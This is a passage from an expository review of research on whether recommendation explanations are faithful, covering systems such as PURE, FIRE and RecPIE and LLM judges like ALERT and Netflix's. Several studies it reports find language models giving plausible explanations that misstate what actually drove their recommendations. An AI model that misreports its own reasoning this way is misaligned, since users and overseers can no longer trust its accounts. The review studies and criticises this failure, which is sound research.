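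A user may love novels about offices without ever having reviewed one, but the user check counts a lack of evidence as a lack of interest. Kabongo and Guigue's method similarly counts a claim as unsupported if the review doesn't mention it. Wang acknowledges that the measure is strict but argues that every feature in a short explanation serves as a reason. Similarity between features is also an imperfect guide to taste. Models of this kind often give opposites similar numbers, so a user who has praised fast pacing might appear to like slow pacing too.

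The item check can also be wrong, because it treats any feature missing from the item's list as invented and because lists go out of date. For example, a restaurant's terrace can close while the database still lists it. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that current measures of factuality do not fully capture changing conditions. Some measures it covers check only whether recommended items exist in the catalogue.

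### How PURE selects evidence before writing

Wang's system, PURE, tries to prevent preference inconsistency by choosing the evidence before a language model writes the explanation. It searches a knowledge graph for paths that connect items in the user's history to the recommended item. These paths can justify the recommendation, but they may not be the reason the recommender made it.

Most recommended items have many such paths, and the most obvious ones tend to be generic, like the one from *Interstellar* through "Drama Film" to *Dark Water*. PURE gives each point on a path a specificity score:

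specificity = 0.27 × structural + 0.31 × semantic + 0.42 × preference

The structural part is lower for points with many connections, and the semantic part is lower for points whose connections spread over many unrelated subjects. The preference part is higher for points that resemble the user's interests, with more weight on past items similar to the recommended one. PURE then averages the specificity of the points on a path and multiplies the result by the similarity between the whole path and the user's interests.

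If PURE simply took the five highest scores, it might choose five paths about the same director. It therefore adds paths one at a time, each time picking the one with the highest value of

0.6 × path score − 0.4 × similarity to the closest path already chosen

Suppose PURE has chosen one path and two remain. The first has a score of 0.7 but a similarity of 0.9 to the chosen path, so its value is 0.42 − 0.36 = 0.06. The second has a score of only 0.5 but a similarity of 0.2, so its value is 0.30 − 0.08 = 0.22. PURE picks the second path because its value is higher.

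Llama 3.1 8B then writes the explanation from a numerical summary of the chosen paths, along with text about the user's history and the item. Wang compared PURE with six other systems, all using the same language model, on books, films and television, and businesses reviewed on Yelp. Each cell in the table gives the item error rate, then the user error rate.

| System | Books | Films and television | Yelp |
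|---|---|---|---|
| MAPLE | 29.5% / 42.1% | 25.5% / 38.5% | 32.4% / 35.9% |
| G-Refer, which also retrieves evidence from a graph | 11.2% / 45.5% | 9.5% / 31.5% | 18.6% / 55.2% |
| PURE without path selection | 11.5% / 38.5% | 9.5% / 32.2% | 12.5% / 29.5% |
| PURE | 9.8% / 16.8% | 8.2% / 14.5% | 7.3% / 12.1% |

An explanation can be accurate about the item without fitting the user's tastes. When G-Refer explained book recommendations, nearly nine in ten of the features it mentioned were true of the book, but almost half did not fit the reader's known tastes. For books and films, path selection in PURE more than halved the user error rate but barely changed the item error rate. When Wang restricted PURE to facts directly attached to the item, item errors on Yelp fell slightly, to 6.8%, but user errors rose to 39.5%.

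PURE has an advantage on the user check because it selects paths for their similarity to the user's interests, which is very close to what the check measures. Wang says the measure was not used in training, which rules out direct optimisation, but the overlap remains and makes human judgments important. Fifteen graduate students compared explanations from PURE and G-Refer for 450 recommendations, with three students judging each pair. They read a summary of the user's past reviews and picked the explanation that better matched the user's preferences, or called it a tie.

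The majority's choice agreed with the user error rate in 75% of pairs for films, 80% for books and 84% for Yelp. This is good evidence that the measure can distinguish PURE's explanations from G-Refer's, but weaker evidence that it could rank two systems of similar quality, because PURE scored far better than G-Refer on it. The students also had only a summary of the user's reviews, so they could not have known about a taste the user had never written about.

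In a separate comparison, people judged which explanation was more helpful and convincing, and they chose PURE's over those from MAPLE and G-Refer 52% to 65% of the time. PURE's explanations had fewer errors, but they also differed in style and detail, so this preference does not show that people noticed the errors.

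## Checking whether the stated reason was the real one

Researchers can use reviews, catalogues and viewing histories to find false facts in an explanation, but these sources don't record why the recommender picked the item. To check the stated reason, researchers have to compare the explanation with what the recommender does. Silva did this with Feature Importance Agreement, which involves deleting preferences from a model's input, and others have tried several different methods.

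### Adding up ratings or averaging them

The check is easiest when an explanation names a rule, because anyone can apply the rule and see whether it gives the same result. Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2025), in *Consistent Explainers or Unreliable Narrators?*, did this for group recommendations, such as a film for four friends to watch together. A group recommender needs a rule for combining the members' ratings. It can pick the film with the highest total rating, the highest average among the people who rated it, or the highest single rating, a rule called "most pleasure".

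If everybody has rated every film, adding the ratings and averaging them rank the films in the same order, because every total is divided by the same number. The two orders can differ when a rating is missing, as in this made-up example.

| Film | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Dan | Sum | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 70 | 60 | 70 | 280 | 70.0 | 80 |
| B | 90 | 90 | 85 | not rated | 265 | 88.3 | 90 |
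| C | 100 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 250 | 62.5 | 100 |

Adding the ratings selects film A, averaging them selects B, and the "most pleasure" rule, which uses the highest single rating, selects C. If a model recommends A with the explanation that it chose the film with the highest average, the explanation is wrong. If it recommends B with the same explanation, the explanation fits the recommendation, but the model may still have used another rule. For example, B also has the highest minimum rating, so a model using that rule to avoid upsetting anyone would have recommended it too.

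Waterschoot and colleagues generated 1,500 random tables of ratings from 0 to 100, each with four people and 25, 50 or 75 items. Four fairly small models with downloadable weights each returned a list of ten items and an explanation of how they chose them. The researchers compared the lists with those from standard rules, using a score that is 1 for a perfect match and gives more weight to the top of the list. They also used keywords to sort the explanations by the method each one described. In the table below, the first figure in each cell is for 25 items and the second is for 75.

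| Model | Match with adding | Match with most pleasure | Claimed averaging | Claimed similarity | Claimed diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.92 / 0.77 | 0.88 / 0.69 | 21% / 74% | 26% / 75% | 15% / 6% |
| Mistral NeMo | 0.89 / 0.74 | 0.86 / 0.66 | 67% / 78% | 1% / 1% | 11% / 64% |
| Gemma 3 | 0.91 / 0.72 | 0.95 / 0.72 | 74% / 79% | 5% / 1% | 27% / 26% |
| Phi-4 | 0.91 / 0.81 | 0.91 / 0.78 | 97% / 94% | 0% / 1% | 28% / 46% |
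| Random list | 0.67 / 0.41 | 0.66 / 0.42 | – | – | – |

Most of the lists were consistent with adding up the ratings, while the explanations usually mentioned averaging. All four people had rated every item, so the two rules gave identical lists, as the paper points out. The mention of averaging is therefore not evidence of a false account, although the paper's summary treats it as a discrepancy. Repeating the experiment with some ratings missing would show which rule the models' lists fit better.

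Gemma 3's explanations are more likely to be false. They usually described averaging the ratings, which ranks items the same way as adding them when everyone rates every item. But the model's lists matched the "most pleasure" rule, which ranks items by their highest rating, slightly better than they matched adding, both for 25 items and for 50 (0.84 against 0.82 for 50). These gaps are small, and the rules are hard to tell apart in random data because an item with a high total often has a high top rating too.

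The claims about diversity are more suspicious. The items had labels such as "Item_12" and no titles, genres or descriptions, so the models had almost no way to judge whether a list was diverse. Waterschoot and colleagues suggest that the models did mix several criteria, which could partly explain why they matched the adding rule less well when there were more items. But the models may also have made more arithmetic mistakes, since they had to work from up to 300 ratings without writing out any calculations. A comparison between the lists whose explanations claimed diversity and the other lists would help to settle this, but the paper does not report one.

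Some explanations were too vague to check. With 25 items, 76% of Llama's explanations cited popularity without defining it, as in "I recommended the most popular items", a statement that no list could prove wrong.

### Removing films to find the ones that mattered

Most recommenders don't follow a rule that fits in a sentence. For these, software can look for a counterfactual explanation, a set of past interactions whose removal would change the recommendation. An example is "If you had not watched these 12 films, we would not have recommended this one." This explanation is reliable because the software has tested it by running the recommender without the 12 films.

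Cahlik, Mohammadi and colleagues (2026), in *From Counterfactual Edits to Human Narratives*, tried to make these sets readable. They trained a neural network on MovieLens-1M, a public collection of film ratings, and used seven existing methods to find films whose removal pushed a user's top recommendation out of the top five. The sets averaged 10 to 21 films, depending on the method, which was too many to show a user. The researchers therefore gave a language model up to 20 of these decisive films and up to 20 others from the user's history, and had it summarise what set the decisive ones apart. They gave it only genres and release years, not titles, so that it wouldn't use its own knowledge of the films. A typical summary was that the user had watched "mystery and action films from 1970s to 1990s".

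Cahlik and colleagues scored the summaries on two measures:

correctness = (1/n) × Σ match(summary, decisive film)

informativeness = correctness − (1/m) × Σ match(summary, other film)

Here *n* and *m* are the numbers of decisive and other films in the samples, and *match* is 1 if the summary fits the film and 0 otherwise. A small classifier trained on human judgments decided whether the summary fit each film. It was right in 92 of 100 test cases.

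Suppose a summary fits 10 of 20 decisive films and 6 of 20 others. Its correctness is 10/20 = 0.5, and its informativeness is 10/20 − 6/20 = 0.2. Informativeness is meant to penalise vagueness. The summary "You watched films" would have a correctness of 1 but an informativeness of 0, because it fits every film in both groups.

The researchers tested three language models with each of the seven search methods, before and after preference tuning. Preference tuning trains a model on pairs of summaries in which one is marked as better. The table gives the lowest and highest averages among the 21 combinations.

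| Measure | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.29 to 0.43 | 0.32 to 0.52 |
| Informativeness | 0.07 to 0.18 | 0.08 to 0.22 |
| Linguistic quality | 0.62 to 0.91 | 0.59 to 0.86 |

The summaries were mostly well written, but before tuning they fitted fewer than half of the decisive films on average. The summaries with the highest correctness, 0.52, had an informativeness of only 0.13 because they also fitted 39% of the films outside the decisive set. One published example, "comedy films from 1980s and 1990s", fitted 25% of the decisive films and 45% of the others, so it would mislead a user about which films in her history led to the recommendation.

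Cahlik and colleagues conclude that summarising makes counterfactual explanations more accessible "without losing their causal grounding", but their results do not establish this. Removing the original set of films is known to change the recommendation. A summary that leaves out half of those films and includes many others is a new claim, which the researchers could test by removing every film that fits the summary and running the recommender again. They would also need to remove the same number of random films for comparison, because deleting a large part of anyone's history will probably change their recommendations.

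People labelled examples to train the classifiers, but the researchers did not ask any users whether the summaries helped them.

### Several sets can be equally decisive

A recommendation can have more than one counterfactual explanation. *Counterfactual Profile Perturbations for Recommendation Explanations* (Varasteh, McKinnie and Burke, 2026) compares an improved version of LXR, one of the seven methods that Cahlik and colleagues used, with a simpler method that removes the films most similar to the recommended one. Both methods usually found a set of films whose removal changed the recommendation, but the two sets had little in common, with an overlap between 0.16 and 0.36 on a scale where 1 means identical.

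Suppose a recommender suggests *Interstellar* to anyone who has watched at least four of five particular space films. For a user who has watched all five, removing any two is enough to lose the recommendation. That gives ten different pairs, each a valid counterfactual explanation, although all five films matter equally. A counterfactual explanation therefore proves that removing the named films changes the result, but not that they were the only reason or even the main one. Because more than one set of films can be decisive, a summary with low correctness for one set might score better for another.

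The search methods only partly explain the long lists. Varasteh and colleagues tried every possible combination for the MovieLens users for whom LXR had already found a set of at most 20 films. The smallest sets that worked still averaged seven films, and the researchers expect users to struggle with more than five. Some very popular items may have no such set, because the recommender would suggest them whatever the user had watched.

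### Writing from the features that moved the prediction

In *FIRE*, Sani, Meskin and colleagues (2025) first identify what influenced a prediction and then have a language model write about it, rather than checking a finished text. GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model, reads past reviews and lists what each customer needed and what each hotel, film or restaurant offered. Software groups these phrases into topics, such as cleanliness or dining options. XGBoost, a program that combines many decision trees, uses the topics to predict whether a customer's opinion will be positive, neutral or negative. GPT-4.1-mini then writes an explanation of 20 to 30 words based on the topics that contributed most to the prediction, as measured by Shapley values.

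FIRE predicted opinions about as well as the systems Sani and colleagues compared it with. It scored 0.73 for hotels, compared with 0.74 for the best competitor, and 0.65 for restaurants, compared with 0.63 for the best competitor.

If the language model follows its instructions, the topics in a FIRE explanation did influence the prediction. The explanation can still misrepresent how, because the ranking, like the one in Leng and colleagues' system, doesn't account for whether a topic raised or lowered the prediction. The paper's description of the prompt doesn't mention the direction of each topic's effect either, so the model could present a hotel's location as a reason to stay there when it had lowered the prediction.

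The prompt also tells the model to connect something the user needs with something the item offers, which can produce a false reason from accurate details. In one failure that Sani and colleagues print, the explanation matches the guest's wish for varied food with reliable service and spacious bathrooms. These topics may each have influenced the prediction, but the connection between them probably did not.

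Sani and colleagues usefully distinguish explanations that are faithful to the data from those that are faithful to the model. PRAG, an earlier system, builds its texts from other customers' reviews, so it mentions details such as a leaky shower that may be true but need not have affected the prediction. The researchers' alignment score compares the needs and features in each explanation with those in the user's own review of the item, so it does not measure faithfulness to the model either. FIRE matched the need in 50% to 57% of cases and the feature in 24% to 50%. These figures measure how well it predicted what customers would write about, which is the standard the researchers criticise elsewhere. They could have measured faithfulness to the model by checking how often the explanations mentioned the topics with the highest Shapley values, and whether they gave the direction of those topics'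 effects correctly.

### Four recommendations with obvious reasons

In *Can Explanations Improve Recommendations?*, Wang, Li and Chen (2025) make the explanation part of the recommender. In their system, RecPIE, a language model writes one reason why a user might like a place and one why she might not. A second program predicts her rating from both texts and her past visits. Training rewards the language model when its texts make the predictions more accurate.

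The text therefore affects the recommendation, but the reason it gives may not. The second program converts each text into a list of numbers, and its recommendation could depend on a place name or a turn of phrase instead of the argument. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation can be useful for prediction without being faithful, and they ran several tests to check whether theirs were faithful.

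One of these, "white-box recovery", tests whether explanations identify the right cause when the cause is already known. Wang and colleagues used common sense to pick four Google Maps recommendations whose reasons seemed obvious. In one, a user who had been to Joy Sushi and Yugen Ramen got a recommendation for Gochi Japanese Fusion Tapas. An explanation passed if it mentioned at least one of the two restaurants the user had visited. RecPIE and the four systems it was compared with passed all four cases, a result the researchers call a basic sanity check.

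The test is also weak because nobody confirmed that the recommender had relied on the Japanese restaurants. The "known" cause was the researchers' guess, and a language model with no connection to the recommender could pass by reading the names of the places. With only four cases, a system that passes 80% of the time would pass all four about 41% of the time. In a stronger test, researchers would build a rule into the recommender, such as always matching the category of the most recent visit, hide it from the language model, and check hundreds of explanations against it.

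Another of their tests is more informative because it uses the recommender. The researchers removed a place from the user's history and recorded how much the predicted rating changed, comparing a place the explanation mentioned with one it did not. For RecPIE, removing a mentioned place changed the prediction 1.71 times as much as removing an unmentioned one. For the other systems, the ratio was between 1.04 and 1.49, where 1 would mean that mentioned places mattered no more than the rest.

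So RecPIE's explanations tend to mention the places that matter more, but they leave out a lot. Suppose a user has visited five places and the explanation mentions two. If each mentioned place has 1.71 times the effect of each other place, the two account for 3.42 of a total of 6.42, or 53% of the influence measured this way. The three unmentioned places account for the other 47%.

Wang and colleagues also count people's judgments as supporting evidence. In their study, 566 participants chose RecPIE's explanation as the most informative of five in 61.5% of cases. The study used only three recommendations, and such choices measure an explanation's plausibility, not its faithfulness.

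### When the language model is the recommender

A chatbot that recommends films can be tested in a similar way, by changing what the user tells it. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes a test that adds one fact to the prompt. A faithful explanation should mention the fact if and only if it changed the model's decision. For example, a user could ask for a thriller, then ask again in a new conversation and add that she will be watching with her mother.

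| | The explanation mentions her mother | It does not mention her mother |
|---|---|---|
| The recommended film changes | faithful | leaves out a real influence |
| The film stays the same | claims an influence that did not exist | faithful |

The paper uses the outcome as a reward in training, so that models learn to give explanations that pass.

Asking the model what would have changed its answer is less dependable. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) tested models' replies to this question by making the suggested change and running the model again in a fresh conversation, so that the earlier exchange could not affect the answer. It found the replies unreliable. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) compared the concepts that most affect a model's answers with those its explanations mention, and found explanations that were plausible but misrepresented what had influenced the answer.

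*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports more encouraging results. It proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict how the model will answer related questions, and it reports that models' explanations do help. These findings are compatible with the less encouraging ones, because an explanation can be a good guide to a model's general behaviour and still be wrong about what would change a particular answer. For example, a user who knows that a chatbot tends to recommend recent films could allow for that, even if the chatbot cannot identify which of her remarks led to a particular suggestion.

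All such tests have to allow for answers that vary by chance. *From Plausible to Actionable* criticises existing tests because they rarely measure separately how sensitive a model is to the wording of its prompt. In *Understanding Mobile App Recommendation Dynamics in General-Purpose LLMs*, Motger, Franch and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked ten models to list 20 apps for a task such as making photo collages. Lists from the same model and the same prompt had an average overlap of only 0.678, where 1 means identical. If a chatbot suggests a different film after the user mentions her mother, it might have done so without the mention. A proper test would run the prompt many times with the mention and many times without it, then compare how often each film appears.

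Motger and colleagues also collected 16 ranking criteria stated in the models' answers, such as user ratings and security, and prompted the models to rank apps by one criterion at a time. The average overlap with the models' ordinary lists fell to 0.592, ranging from 0.454 for security and privacy to 0.642 for interface quality and device compatibility. When ranking apps for keeping up with friends by security, five models put Threema, a private messaging app, in their top five, although it had not appeared in any of their ordinary lists of 20.

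If one of those models had given security as the main basis for its ordinary list, the experiment would be good evidence against that explanation. But it cannot rule out that security was one of several criteria the model balanced. Motger and colleagues advise users to treat the reasons a model gives as "indicative rather than verified".

These tests can only find influences that somebody thinks to vary. A company might give its chatbot hidden instructions to favour films it owns. Changing the user's message would not reveal this, because the instructions would apply to every version. Removing the instructions and comparing the recommendations would reveal it, but only the company can do that.

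## Using language models as judges of explanations

Researchers often use an LLM judge, a language model that rates or checks explanations in place of people. They do this because user studies require many paid participants, and because testing an explanation by deleting parts of a user's history requires access to the recommender.

A judge's prompt usually describes a situation, gives the recommended item and its explanation, and asks for ratings in a fixed format. Wardatzky and colleagues gave their judges the same six statements they gave their participants and asked for a short reason with each rating. A statement such as "I am satisfied with the explanation" has no correct answer, so a judge that rates it is predicting an opinion.

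To verify an explanation, a language model is given a claim and a record, such as a product specification or a viewing log, and judges whether the record supports the claim. A model can rate the claim that a backpack is waterproof as convincing without any information about the backpack. To verify that claim, it needs the specification, and it should answer "not found" if the specification doesn't mention water. Kabongo and Guigue used Llama 3.1 to check claims against reviews in this way.

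### GPT-4 against two annotators

The early result in favour of language models as judges comes from *Large Language Models as Evaluators for Recommendation Explanations* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), which tested whether these models can predict users' ratings of explanations. The ratings came from an earlier study in which 39 people each judged explanations of eight films recommended to them, about 2,500 texts in all. Most of the texts came from templates and other people wrote the rest, so the 2024 study offers little evidence about how judges handle fluent texts by language models.

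Six language models and two human annotators then rated the same texts. The models' prompt contained only the film's name and the explanation. The table shows how closely the users' ratings correlated with those of the annotators and of GPT-4, the best model on average. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match, and 0 would mean no relationship.

| What users rated | Two annotators, averaged | GPT-4 |
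|---|---|---|
| The explanation is convincing | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| I understand why the film is recommended | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| The explanation is consistent with my interests ("accuracy") | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| I am satisfied with the explanation | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| Average | 0.19 | 0.21 |

GPT-4 did slightly better than the annotators and cost about 2.6 cents per text instead of 11. But the annotators are a weak standard of comparison, because they were also guessing at strangers' opinions. With a correlation of 0.21, GPT-4's ratings account for only about 4% of the variation in users' ratings. The result also depends on the prompt. GPT-4's average correlation fell to 0.15 when the researchers asked about each of the four statements separately instead of all at once.

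"Accuracy" in this study means fit with the user's interests, not truth. The best accuracy score, 0.29, came from Qwen1.5-14B, a fairly small model whose prompt contained nothing about those interests, so it could not have compared the explanations with the user's taste. It probably recognised kinds of explanation that seem fitting to most people. Adding information about the user to the prompt did not help.

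### ALERT and its deliberately bad explanations

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ALERT*, gave their judges more information. Their benchmark contains 2,761 Amazon purchases in 15 categories. For each one, the judge gets the customer's earlier purchases, the product's title, price and seller, and two competing explanations, and it picks the better explanation on four criteria:

- reasoning that fits the customer's history and the item's details;
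- clear and concise language;
- an engaging narrative that helps the customer imagine using the product;
- a neutral tone that avoids a sales pitch.

The judge compares the texts on one criterion at a time, and the majority of the four results decides. Li and colleagues built two judges. ALERT-Gen uses Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, which writes out its reasoning and can return a tie. ALERT-Disc uses ArmoRM, a model that scores each text, and the text with the higher score wins.

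To test the judges, the researchers spoiled explanations in seven ways and checked how often each judge preferred the original. Guessing would pick the original half the time. The last column shows the majority choice of nine crowd workers.

| How the researchers spoiled the text | Factual error? | ALERT-Gen | ALERT-Disc | Crowd workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped the product for another | yes, about the item | 98% | 98% | 92% |
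| Asked for false specifications | yes, about the item | 31% | 87% | 35% |
| Swapped the customer for another | often, about the user | 63% | 56% | 7% |
| Removed the purchase history | unsupported claims about the user | 42% | 43% | 20% |
| Asked for jargon | no | 90% | 100% | 90% |
| Stressed trivial benefits | no | 55% | 73% | 9% |
| Dwelt on bad experiences | not necessarily | 67% | 78% | 56% |

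Both judges nearly always noticed an explanation of the wrong product, but they were much worse at noticing subtler errors. ALERT-Gen preferred the original to a text with false specifications only 31% of the time. Many of the other results may have been ties (the paper doesn't say how it counted ties in this test), but a tie would also mean that the judge had missed the error. When the researchers removed the purchase history, so that any claim about the customer's taste had to be a guess, both judges did slightly worse than chance.

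ALERT-Disc's 87% on false specifications may not come from checking facts. It had each product's title, price and seller's name, which rarely reveal dimensions or materials, so it usually could not check the specifications. The prompt for the originals also included style instructions that the prompt for the false versions left out, so ALERT-Disc may have picked the better-written text. The originals may contain false specifications too, because their prompt asked for dimensions, materials and included parts, but the model that wrote them had the same sparse product data.

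The voting rule makes factual errors easier to miss. Only the first criterion mentions consistency with the facts, so a false explanation that is lively, clear and neutral can lose on that criterion and still win by three votes to one.

Li and colleagues also compared the judges with three professional annotators on 88 pairs of explanations. Leaving out ties, ALERT-Disc agreed with the professionals 71% of the time and crowd workers agreed 69% of the time. With ties included, the rates were 54% and 55%. ALERT-Disc cost 9 cents for the whole set, and the crowd workers cost $285. These results strongly support using ALERT-Disc to predict preferences. They are little evidence that it can judge whether explanations are true, since the crowd workers it matched chose the text written for the right customer in only 7% of the swapped cases.

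### Fourteen judges gave the grounded text the lowest marks

Wardatzky and colleagues had 14 language models rate all 18 kinds of explanation in their study, which produced almost nine million ratings. The table compares the models' average ratings with those of the 216 participants for the five kinds that both groups rated.

| What the writing model's prompt contained besides the title | Judges' average | People's average |
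|---|---|---|
| The viewing history | 3.58 | 3.49 |
| Nothing about the user; a lay reader, the aim of transparency | 3.55 | 3.63 |
| The viewing history, a lay reader, the aim of transparency | 3.54 | 3.57 |
| The viewing history, a lay reader | 3.47 | 3.49 |
| The recommender's path | 2.61 | 3.12 |

The language model judges gave their highest scores to the explanations based only on the viewing history, while people preferred the ungrounded ones. But the judges' scores for these two kinds differed by just 0.04 points, which is too little to conclude that they could tell real histories from invented ones. The judges also ranked the path text last by a much wider margin than people did. Like people, they gave higher ratings to texts that were longer and harder to read.

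The judges could not have verified the path text, because their prompt contained three of the user's films but not the path.

The ratings also depended on which model gave them. The judges' agreement on scores, measured by Krippendorff's α, never exceeded 0.30, well below the usual minimum of 0.67, and was zero or lower for scrutability. Kendall's τ, which measures agreement on order, averaged 0.66. Ignoring ties, that means two judges typically put about 83% of pairs in the same order. The measures can differ this much because two judges can order texts the same way but score them differently, as when one gives two texts 4 and 3 and the other gives them 3 and 2.

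Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer gave significantly higher ratings than larger ones. A company that switched to a smaller, cheaper judge could therefore get higher scores without changing its explanations.

A persuasive explanation also affected how judges rated the film itself. They rated whether the recommendation was of high quality and fitted "my taste". DeepSeek's average rating ranged from 1.33 to 3.11 across the kinds of explanation, even though the films and viewing histories were the same for each.

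The judges disagreed most often about explanations generated from prompts with no information about the user. Perhaps only some judges detected that an explanation cited films missing from the list. Their written reasons for the ratings might show whether this happened, but the paper doesn't analyse them. Wardatzky and colleagues recommend using judges to choose which explanations to test on people, and checking the facts separately.

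### A truthful explanation scored 1.01 out of 5 for transparency

In a 2026 workshop paper, Oshchepkov and Tommasel compared template explanations with explanations generated from four kinds of prompt. The minimal prompt contained the item and one sentence about the recommendation method. The context-rich prompt added the user's profile and recent choices. The third included an instruction to reason about the user's preferences before writing, and the fourth included an instruction to write in the voice of a critic. GPT-4.1-mini judged all the explanations, including its own.

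The most revealing results are for the recommender that ranks items by popularity alone. These are the judge's scores for its song recommendations:

| Kind of explanation | Persuasiveness | Transparency | "Accuracy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 1.97 | 1.01 | 2.76 |
| Minimal prompt | 2.79 | 1.96 | 2.59 |
| Context-rich | 4.03 | 3.52 | 4.59 |
| Reasoning first | 4.08 | 3.71 | 4.75 |
| Critic's voice | 4.36 | 3.40 | 4.62 |

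The template gave the true reason, but the judge scored it almost as low as possible for transparency. The judge's prompt contained the user's profile, the song and the explanation, but no description of how the recommender worked, so the judge could not tell that the reason was true.

The "accuracy" score, which is meant to measure consistency with the user's known preferences, has the same limitation. The judge can use the user's profile to check whether a text attributes the right tastes to them, but it can check facts about the song only from memory. The template scored only 2.76, although "this song is popular" cannot conflict with anyone's preferences. The judge seems to have marked it down for not mentioning the user's preferences, which suggests that it did not measure even consistency very strictly.

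When the recommender compared users with similar listeners, the templates could name an artist the user often played, and they scored a perfect 5.00 for accuracy. The language model's texts scored between 4.52 and 4.89. This fits the idea that the score mainly measures how well a text refers to the profile.

According to the study's summary, the judge rated all the language model's explanations above templates. This is true on average, but for recommendations by matrix factorization, explanations from the minimal prompt scored slightly below templates for both songs (3.62 against 3.71) and films (3.68 against 3.71).

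The judge also gave nearly identical scores for persuasiveness and satisfaction throughout, so the overall average counts nearly the same rating twice. For songs, the prompt using a critic's voice has the highest published average, but if the two scores were counted as one, the prompt that asked for reasoning would lead by 4.32 to 4.30.

### Giving the judge a record to check

Recent models can check claims well when the prompt contains the source. *When Citations Mislead* (2026) gave seven models full court opinions and asked whether the opinions supported particular claims. Six of the seven were right more than 90% of the time. The models were better at recognising contradictions than at noticing that an opinion contained no support for a claim.

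That weakness matters for recommendations because many invented claims have no support in the user's data but don't contradict it either. A viewing history seldom refutes "you love family dramas", even when it contains no evidence for it. One remedy is to reject by default. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Reliable and Explainable Offline Evaluation in Top-K Recommendation* (2026) does this when judging recommendations, by prompting the judge to cite evidence and reject an item unless the evidence clearly supports a match. A judge of explanations could follow the same rule.

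A language model that judges explanations with 90% accuracy can still raise mostly false alarms if few of the explanations are false. Suppose 50 of 1,000 explanations are false, and the model classifies 90% of both the true and the false ones correctly. It flags 45 false explanations and 95 true ones, so only about a third of those it flags are false.

A verifying judge also checks only the claims it is prompted to check. In the audit for *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations*, GPT-5.2 found support for almost every sustainability claim. Two people checked 59 of the texts. One agreed with the judge on 98.3% of them and the other on 100%. But there were almost no errors, so a judge that always answered "supported" would have agreed with them about as often.

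The texts did contain other unsupported claims. For about a third of the texts, the prompt told the writing model to state what similar customers "actually did", but gave it no data about other customers. One text claimed that "many guests booking in this area" had chosen a hotel for its environmental certificate. The audit checked whether the hotel had the certificate, but not whether guests had chosen it for that reason. Such claims influenced participants, who picked a sustainable item 67% of the time after reading them, compared with 54% when the text only named the certificate or packaging.

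### A judge in use at Netflix

Netflix uses judges to screen explanations that compare a recommended title with one the member has watched. Kong, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations*, describe three judges, one for each condition an explanation must meet. Each judge's prompt contains the explanation, data about both titles and a set of rules. The researchers refined the rules using about 900 human-labelled examples, 54% of which were failures. If an explanation fails, the writing model receives the judge's reason and tries again, up to three times. If it still fails, the software drops the explanation.

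Retries make good explanations more likely, but they also give bad ones more chances to pass. If every draft contained one error and the judge had a 90% chance of catching each error, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of four drafts would pass would be 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%.

Every week, at least three people rated each of about 300 sampled texts. To pass, the judge had to match their majority verdict at a rate no more than two standard deviations below the individual raters' average. It passed every week during a five-week trial. However, this threshold is lower when the raters disagree. If three raters matched the majority 95%, 85% and 75% of the time, a judge would need only 65%. Kong and colleagues don't publish the judge's scores or the three conditions, so outsiders can't tell how many false claims it misses.

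In the trial of tens of millions of members, explanations increased viewing of titles new to the member by 0.2% and sessions in which the member found something to play by 0.3%. The comparison group got no explanations, so these gains don't show what the judge contributed.

### What a viewing history and a path can add

A judge can use a viewing history to verify that a user watched *Interstellar*, but the history is weaker evidence of what she likes. In *From Prompting to Behavioral Alignment*, Ziabari, Chan and colleagues (2026) gave a language model real Netflix histories and asked it to argue both that a member would play something from a row of recommended titles and that the member would skip the row. They discarded every pair in which either argument contained a false or unsupported claim, which left 960 of the 1,246 pairs.

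In one example, the argument for playing was the member's recent taste for light-hearted films, and the argument for skipping was a longer record of intense dramas. Both descriptions were fair, and the member skipped the row. A judge checking for what Wang calls preference inconsistency faces the same difficulty, because it could use true facts from the same history to defend or reject many of the reasons an explanation gives. Training the model on what members actually did raised its score for predicting plays and skips by 32% over the untrained version.

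A judge could also use the recommender's path to check the stated cause, but only if the recommender really followed that path. X-KGRank looks up its paths afterwards, so an explanation could match one of them and still give a reason that had no influence on the recommendation.

Hou, Wang and Kang (2026), in *Reasoning with Evidence, Not Merely Rationales*, avoid this problem by changing the recommender. A language model first writes short claims about the user, such as "prefers comfort", each linked to a past review. It then recommends an item using only those claims and the linked reviews. The researchers test whether a claim has support by hiding its review and measuring whether the model becomes less likely to make the claim. They test whether the claim influenced the recommendation, which a judge cannot do from the finished text alone, by deleting the claim and measuring whether the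 item loses some of its lead over other items.

None of these studies gave a judge the item record, the viewing history and a genuine path together. A direct test could start with grounded explanations and change one claim in each: a fact about the item, a film the user supposedly watched, or the reason for the recommendation. Researchers could then compare how often the judge flags the altered and original explanations, with and without each of the three sources.
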